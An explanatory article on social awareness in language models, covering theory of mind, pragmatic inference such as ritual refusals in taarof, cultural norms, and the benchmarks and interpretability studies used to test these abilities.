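# Social awareness in AI systems: theory of mind, pragmatic inference and social norms

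## What social awareness means for a machine

Social awareness is the ability to represent other agents and the groups they form, and to use those representations when responding. Psychologists first studied it in people, and researchers now test for it in AI systems, mainly in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, suppose a host offers a dinner guest more food and the guest replies, "I couldn't possibly." To answer well, the host has to judge whether the guest is still hungry, what the guest means beyond the literal claim of being unable to eat more, and whether manners in that house call for a second offer.

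In taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness, people may refuse things they want and insist on offers they don't mean. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time." The passenger should say he couldn't possibly accept, and pay. Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, recorded Persian speakers in Tehran and London and found that even thanks can be a way of declining an offer. Her speakers felt that an offer honoured both sides, whereas the leading theory of politeness had treated offers as a mild imposition on the hearer.

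What a guest means by "I couldn't possibly" depends on the setting as well as the guest's nationality. Grainger, Kerkam and colleagues (2015) began *Offering and hospitality in Arabic and English* after a trip to a café, where one English member of the group offered everyone coffee. The other English member accepted, and all the Arabic speakers declined, expecting a second offer. After the group talked it over, they recognised the same convention in English, when a guest at someone's home is offered more food.

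Hosts misread ritual refusals in a predictable way. In an anecdote from the Los Angeles Times' *Multicultural Manners* (1994), a music professor from Java declined food twice at the homes of American colleagues, because in Java a guest may say yes only to the third offer. His hosts stopped asking and assumed that he disliked American food, when in fact he was hungry. They took his refusal literally, then misattributed it to a dislike he did not have. Guests can just as easily misread a host's insistence. Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked non-Iranians to imagine a party in Iran where they have already refused chocolate and the host says "I won't take no for an answer." One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Foreign residents in China often feel a similar irritation at persistent hosts, which *Offering food and alcohol in Chinese and English* (2025) attributes to differing conventions.

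The host's three judgments depend on one another, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that half of all guests are still hungry when the host offers a second helping. If only full guests refuse, a refusal means the guest is full. If custom leads every full guest and 95 percent of hungry ones to refuse the first offer, the chance that a refusing guest is hungry drops only from 50 percent to about 49, so the host learns almost nothing. The norm therefore determines how much a refusal reveals about whether the guest wants more. The way the guest refuses can provide further evidence. *Yes or no* (2020), an analysis of 264 role-played conversations in Mandarin, found that ritual refusals tended to be immediate, brief and unsoftened, while real ones often came late, with some hedging and a specific outside reason. A quick "I couldn't possibly" therefore suggests a ritual refusal, at least in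 Mandarin.

### The definition and its four parts

This section's opening definition follows *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 14,381 test items for language models. *AwarenessBench* defines awareness in general as the capacity to represent and use information about a target, and classifies targets by whether they are inside the model and whether they are agents. Social awareness is awareness of agents outside the model, or of the collective they form. The definition has to include the collective because a custom of refusing twice belongs to a group and is more than a fact about one guest's state of mind. Li and colleagues divide social awareness into four parts.

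| Part | What it requires | At the dinner table | Test items | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Attributing beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others, including ones that differ from the facts or from one's own | Is the guest still hungry? | 156 | 19.1% |
| Pragmatic reasoning | Working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and the speaker's likely aims | Is this a refusal or a courtesy? | 240 | 30.6% |
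| Cultural norms | Knowing what a group expects of its members | Should the host offer again? | 150 | 33.3% |
| Social cue recognition | Noticing and combining observable evidence about people | The guest glances at the serving dish | 127 | 33.3% |

Social cue recognition is the easiest of the four parts to merge with another. Li and colleagues call it the "non-pragmatic complement" to pragmatic reasoning and describe it as observing people and putting the observations together. In a written test, though, the question writer has already noticed the cue and described it, so what remains is mostly inference about minds. The items come from an older collection about everyday social situations and ask what people want next, why they acted or how they will feel. One says that Kendall's shirt was torn off while crowd surfing and asks for a description of Kendall, with "someone who likes to party",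 embarrassed and regretful as the options. Such evidence can be grouped under theory of mind with little loss. The other three parts are harder to combine because a state of mind, a speaker's meaning and a group's expectation are different things to get wrong.

Even so, the borders between those three are loose. The theory-of-mind items draw on a collection that includes sarcasm, which most linguists would classify as pragmatics, and a sample pragmatics item is about where Abigail "really" thinks the spinach is, which is a question about a belief. This could be untidy sorting, or it could reflect something about the abilities themselves. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) contrasts the hypothesis that language models use separate internal mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning with the hypothesis that the two share many of their mechanisms.

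Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, use the term more broadly. They start with social factors, such as who is speaking, to whom, in what relationship and under which norms. They then add interaction, meaning exchanges between people and a system over time, and implication, meaning the system's effects on society, from stereotyping to lost jobs. Theory of mind, in their view, is a related but narrower idea, limited to inferring mental states. They also distinguish social awareness from personalization, which fits a system to one individual and can ignore the groups that person belongs to.

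By including effects on society, the broader definition makes social awareness impossible to test by itself, because those effects depend on who deploys a system and for what. A model could understand every diner correctly and still put waiters out of work. Interaction is a better addition to the definition. A host finds out what a guest meant by "I couldn't possibly" partly by offering again and seeing how the guest responds, and no single question with a fixed answer captures that. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their benchmark, which tests each function separately and cannot systematically capture situations that need several at once.

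### Empathy, situational awareness and consciousness

Social awareness is different from empathy, in the sense of feeling what another person feels. A host can work out that a guest is hungry and embarrassed to say so without feeling hungry or embarrassed, and the definition doesn't require a machine to feel anything. Emotion recognition is closer to social awareness but narrower. Correctly labeling a face or a sentence as embarrassed doesn't explain the embarrassment or predict whether a second offer would relieve it or make it worse. Yang and colleagues list emotional intelligence, cultural competence and the ability to take another's perspective among the things a socially aware system should show.

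In Li and colleagues' scheme, situational awareness covers the model's surroundings, excluding other agents. It includes planning, causal inference and the ability to tell whether the model is being tested or is in use. A model could detect that it is being tested and still misread the guest in the test question. The division isn't perfectly clean here either, because the situational category also includes recognizing misuse, and spotting a user's concealed bad purpose looks much like reading an intention.

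Consciousness is the most contentious of the concepts related to social awareness. Li and colleagues propose awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many researchers regard awareness as a prerequisite for it. If they are right, a lack of awareness counts against consciousness, but a system with awareness may still not be conscious. Li and colleagues also advise telling the public plainly that present models are not conscious. Social awareness as defined here refers to function, meaning what a system can represent and use.

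Yang and colleagues doubt that tests can establish even the functional claim. They argue that a person's answers on a theory-of-mind test reflect that person's inner workings, whereas a language model produces a list of likely words: "No ToM required." On this view, a high score proves little, so it would not matter much that the best model Li and colleagues tested scored slightly higher overall than their human participants. Yang and colleagues are right that similar answers can have different causes. But saying that a model produces likely words describes its output without specifying how it computes them. If the computation includes some record of what the guest wants, the model meets the functional definition. Researchers can investigate whether it does by examining the model's internals.

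### How language models learn

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the quantity

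−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model found the real text surprising. People do not appear anywhere in that formula. They appear in the writing. Novels, quarrels on forums and advice columns are easier to predict for a model that represents who knows what and who is only being polite, and this is why anyone looks for social abilities in a system trained to guess the next word.

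A pretrained model only continues text. Given the dinner scene, it may write the host's next line or another page of a novel. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example requests paired with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. They usually follow this with training on preferences, in which people or other models pick the better of two replies and the model is adjusted to make replies like the chosen one more likely. Developers also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, and these models learn to write out their reasoning before they reply. This later training directly affects social behaviour, because someone has to decide what a good reply to "I couldn't possibly" would be.

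### How researchers test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. For the many benchmarks that are multiple choice, the first number to look at is the chance baseline, the score that blind guessing would earn. With three options, it is 33.3 percent. The theory-of-mind baseline in the table above is lower, at 19.1 percent, because some of its questions have many more options; 106 items with four options and 50 with fifteen would give that figure. The same raw score therefore means different things on different parts of the test. If scores are rescaled so that guessing earns zero and a perfect score is 100, a raw score of 50 percent becomes about 38 for theory of mind and 25 for cultural norms.

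For the social parts of their benchmark, Li and colleagues removed every item that three existing models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B) all answered correctly. This keeps the test hard, but because the easy cases are gone, a score of 60 percent does not show how often a model handles ordinary social situations correctly.

There are two common ways to get a multiple-choice answer out of a model. One is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B" and "C" as the next token, or to the full text of each option. This works on a pretrained model that has never learned to answer questions, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it doesn't let the model reason before answering. The other way is to let the model write a reply and have a simple program, a parser, pick out the chosen letter. The model can then be marked wrong because of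 its formatting, and because models often choose their words partly at random, the answer may change from one run to the next.

The test format can even reverse a result. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on written replies to scenarios involving cultural norms. After training, its open-ended replies on one benchmark reflected the relevant norm in 58.8 percent of cases, up from 52.4, but its score on a multiple-choice test of social knowledge fell from 94.0 percent to 83.5.

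Open-ended replies are closer to what a user sees, but they need a judge, which is now usually another language model. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4 each scenario, the reply and a description of what taarof, the Persian code of manners, called for, and asked whether the reply complied. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94 percent of 50 replies checked by hand. Results depend heavily on the criterion used. An off-the-shelf politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent did what taarof required. A judge's scores can also favour one system over another. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, with two human annotators on 50 scenarios. The judge scored the fine-tuned model 12 points above the original at reflecting the relevant norms, while the humans scored it 4 points above.

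## Theory of mind and the tests for it

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. As Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) recount in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Premack and Woodruff meant attributing mental states to oneself and others, and using them to predict behaviour. The word "theory" fits because nobody can observe a belief. A host who thinks a guest believes the stew contains pork can use that unseen belief to predict that she will avoid it, even if the stew is vegetarian.

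### First-order and second-order false beliefs

It is easiest to test whether a child understands another person's belief when that belief is false. If the belief is true, the child can predict where the person will look for an object just by knowing where it is, without considering the person's mind. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore told children a story about a boy, Maxi, whose belief becomes false. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, she eats a piece and moves the rest to a green cupboard. The child then has to say where Maxi will look when he comes home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in the original study none of the 3- to 4-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57 percent of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 percent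 of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

The best-known version comes from a 1985 study of autistic children by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The child knows it is in the box, but Sally did not see Anne move it, so the correct answer is the basket. This is a first-order question because it is about what one person believes about the world.

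One extra event turns the Sally-Anne test into a second-order question, which asks what one person believes about another's belief. Suppose Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket, because Anne wrongly thinks Sally still believes the marble is there. Children get better at such questions between the ages of 5 and 6, according to Beaudoin and colleagues. Researchers can also add more layers of belief. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or slightly below adult level overall, and GPT-4 beat the human participants on sixth-order questions. The sixth-order result is hard to interpret because a sentence with six nested beliefs probably tests a person's memory as much as their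 understanding of minds.

### Seven kinds of mental state

False beliefs are a small part of what people work out about one another. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed 830 studies of children under six and found 220 measures of theory of mind. They sorted these into seven categories and 39 specific abilities, an inventory they call Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS. The table adds a dinner-table question for each category.

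| ATOMS category | A question the host might ask |
|---|---|
| Emotions | Is the guest embarrassed? |
| Desires | Does the guest want more? |
| Intentions | Is the guest getting up to help or to leave? |
| Percepts | Can the guest see the dish behind the flowers? |
| Knowledge | Does the guest know that dessert is coming? |
| Beliefs | Does the guest wrongly think the food is running out? |
| Non-literal communication | Did "I couldn't possibly" mean no? |

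The last category overlaps with pragmatic inference, so the two abilities were not clearly separated even before research on language models began. Beaudoin and colleagues also report that psychologists rely far too heavily on false-belief tasks, often with only one or two questions per child. Researchers who study language models have picked up the same habit. Passing such a task is some evidence that a model can reason about beliefs, and perhaps about percepts and knowledge, but very little evidence that it can reason about desires or emotions.

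### The argument that language models have theory of mind

The argument that set off the current debate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children who pass false-belief tasks show by passing that they have theory of mind.
2. Language models pass false-belief tasks.
3. Passing is evidence of the same ability in a model as in a child.
4. So language models have theory of mind.

Most of the disagreement is about whether passing a theory of mind test means the same thing in a model as in a child. Short versions of the argument tend to leave out the premise that it does.

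The claim about children is reasonably well supported. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that children's scores are stable on retesting and correlate with social abilities such as detecting lies and understanding non-literal language. But few of the measures have been properly checked for accuracy. Some experiments that track where infants look suggest that they understand false beliefs at 15 months, but other laboratories have failed to replicate several of these experiments, and psychologists disagree about what they measure.

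A test-taker can also give the right answer about someone's mind without thinking about that mind. Beaudoin and colleagues mention people dressed in black at a cemetery. An observer can infer that they are sad from the situation alone, because people are usually sad at funerals. A false-belief task tries to prevent this by making the person's belief differ from the facts, but a child who had heard hundreds of such stories could learn that the answer is always the first hiding place. Psychologists rarely worry about this with four-year-olds, who have not heard that many, but a language model may well have been trained on hundreds.

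### Early successes and altered stories

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University made the first prominent claim that language models pass theory-of-mind tests. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The May 2020 version solved about 40 percent, comparable to children aged three and a half, and the January 2022 version solved 70 percent, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have arisen as a by-product of better language skills.

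One of the stories was about a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside and reads the label. GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first tests, correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), one altered story runs as follows, in paraphrase:

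> A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is made of see-through plastic, and its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label.

When Ullman asked GPT-3.5 to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent and "popcorn" 0. It also favored "chocolate" when Sam could not read (98 percent), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97 percent), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87 percent). In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 percent probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

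GPT-3.5 did not fail every time. In a version where Sam is delighted to find the see-through bag, the model was asked what she loves eating and favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but traced it to an extra space in the prompt. That space was enough to change the answer to chocolate, so the model's ability is not reliable.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones and never learned to multiply. This reasoning is sound if the models failed because they couldn't reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the see-through story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. Often the models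 had missed the commonsense fact that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Such gaps in knowledge about seeing explain some of Ullman's results, but not those for the story in which Sam packed the bag herself.

Kosinski later made the test much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each. A model has to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20 percent of the tasks. In the 2024 journal version, GPT-4 solved 75 percent, matching the performance of six-year-olds.

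This scoring rule exaggerates differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that got 90 percent of the prompts right would solve 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, of the tasks, and one that got 98 percent right would solve about 72 percent. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could therefore reflect a modest gain in accuracy on each prompt. But the rule makes it almost impossible to solve a task by guessing, and a model that has learned to answer "the first hiding place" every time will fail.

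Other researchers got similar results with GPT-4. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), GPT-4 matched or beat a sample of 1,907 people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests, but did worse at spotting social gaffes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that GPT-4's training data probably included the published test questions.

### What the word "thinks" does to a model's answers

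Kouwenhoven and colleagues dealt with this worry by including models whose developers publish their training data. They tested 17 models with openly available parameters, from six families: OLMo 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, K2-V2 and Llama 3. For the OLMo models, they searched the training data and confirmed that the test stories were not in it.

The 192 test items came from 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. In half of the versions Ed sees her do it, so his belief about where they are is true, and in the other half he doesn't. Half of the versions end with a sentence about what Ed thinks ("Ed thinks the keys are in the"), and half with a sentence about what he does ("Ed goes to get the keys from the"). The versions otherwise differ only in the order in which they mention the two rooms, so a model cannot score well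 by always naming the one mentioned last. The model's answer is the room to which it assigns a higher probability as the next word.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers at the end of pretraining for the four sizes of OLMo 2, measured in billions (B) of parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Ed's belief | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
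| False | "Ed goes to get…" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False | "Ed thinks…" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True | "Ed goes to get…" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True | "Ed thinks…" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

The last row shows that the two larger models also attribute false beliefs to people who don't have them, so their high scores in the second row aren't evidence of mastery. When Ed has watched Seana move the keys and the sentence begins "Ed thinks", the 13B model completes it with the hall, the wrong location, about four times out of five. Averaged over the four rows, the 13B model gets 64 percent right and the 32B model gets 73 percent.

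The same pattern appeared across the 17 models. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The word "thinks" helped when the belief was false and hurt when it was true. Instruction tuning weakened the effect, while training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. The reasoning result warrants some caution, because the test compared next-word probabilities and gave these models no chance to reason first.

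Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the effect to how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so choosing "Alex thinks that Bo went" hints that Alex may be wrong. A model that has read many such sentences could learn to expect a mismatch between belief and fact whenever "thinks" appears. To test this, they recorded the 7B OLMo 2 model's internal activity on pairs of items that differed only in the final sentence, and took the difference in activity as a "think" direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity raised accuracy on a false-belief story without "thinks" and lowered it on the matching true-belief stories. The verb's influence is therefore a cause of the model's answers.

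Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted something similar in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, where they suggested that a model trained on false-belief tasks would attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with the same outline. But the explanation based on "thinks" is less damning than theirs. The verb also sways people's answers in a similar direction, though less strongly. A reader swayed by it is making a reasonable inference about why the speaker chose that word, but in these stories the inference conflicts with the plot.

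### Stories with fewer clues

In the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994, test-takers explain a character's behaviour instead of naming a location. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and wants to know which of two places his side's tanks are hidden in. The captors expect him to lie. The tanks are in the mountains, and he says so. To get full marks for explaining why, test-takers have to recognise the double bluff, in which he tells the truth because he expects them not to believe him. This requires reasoning about a second-order belief, and knowing the two hiding places doesn't reveal the answer.

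Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, gave 34 stories of this general kind to five models and 30 Hungarian university students. Eight were about human mental states, and the rest about animals or physical events. Each story also had a version without its helpful clues, such as the statement that the prisoner will certainly lie, and one with distractions, such as the prisoner's concussion. A human rater scored every answer from 0 to 2.

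GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students'. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3) scored clearly lower. Unlike GPT-4o and the students, they also did worse on mental states than on physical events. Removing clues lowered the scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 much more than it lowered people's. Distractions significantly lowered the students' scores but not GPT-4o's, though the difference between the two was too uncertain to show that GPT-4o handled distractions better.

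This is better evidence than correctly naming a hiding place, because GPT-4o had to explain the answer and could do so with the clues removed. The evidence is still limited because only ten students read each version, and the study counted five runs of each model as five participants. The original stories have also been in print for decades, and a model could still recognize the famous one about a double bluff after sentences were deleted.

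### Bookkeeping or mind reading

Newer benchmarks use longer stories, more characters and conversations that people join and leave. Models do badly on many of them, but their failures may have little to do with understanding minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways to fail. A model can misread an event, lose track of where things are as events add up, or know all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion about what someone believes or wants.

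In their method, a language model translates the story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. An ordinary program then carries out the actions one at a time, checks that each is possible and records the resulting state of the world. The language model then uses this record to answer the question. If models fail because they lose track of events, the record should help a lot.

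| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the record | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (household actions) | 61.4 | 88.3 | 69.4 | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM (actions and talk) | 41.8 | 88.8 | 58.6 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| FanToM (conversations) | 45.3 | 78.5 | 40.5 | 79.3 | 87.5 |

It helped a great deal. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly because they read and keep records unreliably, and less because they reason poorly about beliefs. They examined 40 of the errors GPT-4o still made on the first two benchmarks and found that 27 were failures of reasoning about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise. In one, Karen opened a microwave, saw chips and left them there, but the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

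Their conclusion depends on where one draws the line between bookkeeping and theory of mind. The program records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. Working out that Sally did not see Anne move the marble is most of the reasoning the Sally-Anne story requires, and ATOMS counts both percepts and knowledge as mental states. The program therefore does part of the mind reading, and the benchmarks may test more theory of mind than Yi and colleagues allow. Their results do show that the hard part for models is keeping this record, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually drew the right conclusion when given an accurate one.

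### Passing in a child and passing in a machine

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it, in which case psychologists have been using bad tests on children for decades. Ullman rejected both options, because evidence about a mind includes what we know of how it works as well as the answers it gives. Hearing "have a nice day" from a recording triggered by a motion detector is different from hearing it from a person. Children get far less language than models do and presumably learn differently, so a test can be valid for children and still show little about a model.

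That reply is fair, but it leaves open what would count as good evidence in a machine. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind is a model of how mental states cause behaviour, and they propose three criteria for it. The model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract enough to apply equally to fruit and films. It should also be consistent, so that predicting an action from a belief agrees with inferring the belief from the action.

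Muchovej and colleagues tested for coherence by describing a room with a box beside a character called Jason and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in them, which may be wrong, and likes at least one of the fruits. If he likes oranges, dislikes apples, and believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, he should walk to the basket. The researchers ran all 243 combinations of beliefs (9), desires (3) and actual contents (9). GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a simple program that combined beliefs, desires and distance than with versions of the program that left something out.

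They then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about which is which. Every case with fruit has an exact counterpart, with waiting in place of walking. If GPT-4o used one general model of people, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other, with a correlation close to 1. The correlation was 0.48 for actions, 0.78 for inferred beliefs, 0.18 for inferred desires and 0.39 when it had to infer both at once.

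Consistency can be checked within a single setting. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a mental state m, given an action a and the other mental states n, should follow

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m).

If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room only when he expects nothing but apples in the box, then when it sees him cross the room, it should infer that he expects only apples there. Its inferences did not match its own predictions in this way. GPT-4o also fell short on an easier test, which checked only whether the mental state it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just seen.

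The title claims more than these results can support. The low correlation for desires may partly reflect the design. In the fruit setting, about 85 percent of the correct predictions are that Jason will open the nearby box, so seeing him open it reveals little about what he likes, and two sensible observers could guess differently. Waiting an hour and a half for a film may also be a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps. The model was compared with programs but not with people, who might not reach a correlation of 1 either. Its failure on the easier consistency test is harder to excuse, because that test compared the model only with itself. All the results come from one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any.

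### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Examining a model's internals gives more direct evidence than its answers do. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These models process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

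In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. A question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found that the model reaches the answer in stages:

1. As it reads, the model gives each character, container and drink a tag that means "first" or "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores Carla's tag and the cup's tag next to the tag for coffee itself. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and beer.
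3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their tags to the end of the text, looks back for the place where both are stored, and picks up the drink's tag, "second".
4. It looks back again for the drink with that tag and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. This suits a system that reads the text from start to finish before it reaches the question, because it can store everything with a tag and later retrieve only what the question requires.

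They tested this account by copying activations from one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama into another. The first run used a second story with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the final token into a run on the original story. When they copied from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", which shows that it had already retrieved the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is the wrong answer there and does not occur in the second story. This makes sense only if the activations at that stage held the instruction "first drink" and the model then looked it up in the story it was reading.

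A third lookback handles what characters can see. If the story says that Bob cannot observe Carla, the correct answer to what he believes is in the cup is "unknown". If he can, the model creates another tag at the sentence that says so and uses it to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. Replacing the activations for that sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

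This counts against the view that models only match the surface of familiar stories. For these stories, the models keep a record of each character's information and update it according to who can see whom. The stories are very simple, though, and a character who misses an event usually ends up with no belief about it rather than a false one. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds, not how often. A model could also use most of the same machinery to track which of two boxes holds a key, a task that involves no minds. The visibility tag looks most like theory of mind, but Prakash and colleagues were less certain about what it retrieves.

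### Human shortcuts and non-human minds

In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) observes that most researchers who examine language models end up sceptical that they have theory of mind, and that the field has no agreed formal definition of it. The best reply to these sceptics is that adults also reason imperfectly about beliefs. Adults got 83 percent of the false-belief questions right in the set that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, and the word "thinks" swayed them too. On the Strange Stories, a few irrelevant sentences lowered students' scores. Nobody concludes that these people lack theory of mind. If people can have the ability and still take shortcuts and make mistakes, then finding shortcuts and mistakes in a model cannot show that it lacks the ability.

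A theory of mind does not have to be the human one. Muchovej and colleagues point out that theories of mind differ between children and adults and between humans and other primates, and they designed their consistency tests so that a strange but consistent theory could pass. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, go further and propose a separate category for systems that perform like people but work differently inside.

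The reply works against Ullman's early argument that isolated failures should settle the matter, but it is weaker against the larger failures. People lean slightly towards false beliefs when they read "thinks", whereas the 13B OLMo 2 model got four out of five true-belief questions wrong. Even a non-human theory would have to be coherent, and GPT-4o's inferences about Jason did not fit its predictions about him. Pang and colleagues recommend testing models as researchers have tested animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and looking for several kinds of evidence that agree. By that standard, there is now a fairly good case that models do some tracking of what others know, because the experiments on lookbacks agree with the high scores that models get when a program keeps the record for them. The case that models have a general theory of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour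 is much weaker. The evidence on both points also comes from old models. Muchovej and colleagues ran the fruit and film tests only on GPT-4o, and the newest models in any of these studies date from late 2025.

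## Acting on what others believe and know

Applied theory of mind, which some papers call functional theory of mind, is the ability to act well on an inferred mental state, as opposed to answering a question about it. Suppose a shopper takes a sealed carton of milk to the till, and the milk has gone sour. A language model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is spoiled, but then fail to use that answer and predict that she will report the milk instead of paying for it.

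Some researchers test applied theory of mind by asking the model to use the shopper's belief in a further judgment, such as what she will do next. Others make the model a participant that has to choose its own moves based on what someone else knows. Only the tests with a participant measure applied theory of mind in full, because predicting that the shopper will pay is still answering a question.

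### Predicting a move and responding to it

In false-belief tasks, and in most of the benchmarks that followed them, the test-taker has to say what a character thinks or will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such benchmarks are broken as tests of language models. Psychologists can assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will use the prediction when deciding what to do, but this isn't a safe assumption for a language model, whose explanation of a choice may be convincing yet have little to do with how it made the choice.

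Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to predict the opponent's next move. They scored the play by regret, which is the reward a perfect player would have earned minus the reward the model earned, added up over the rounds:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who always wins has a regret of 0 per round, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1.

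| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves correctly almost every time but still played about as badly as a random player. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often makes sense against an unknown opponent because it leaves no pattern to exploit, but it misses most of the available wins against one who only plays rock. The DeepSeek model, trained to reason before it answers, predicted poorly but played almost perfectly. It played worse against a tit-for-tat opponent, which responds to the model's own moves, and its regret rose to 0.91.

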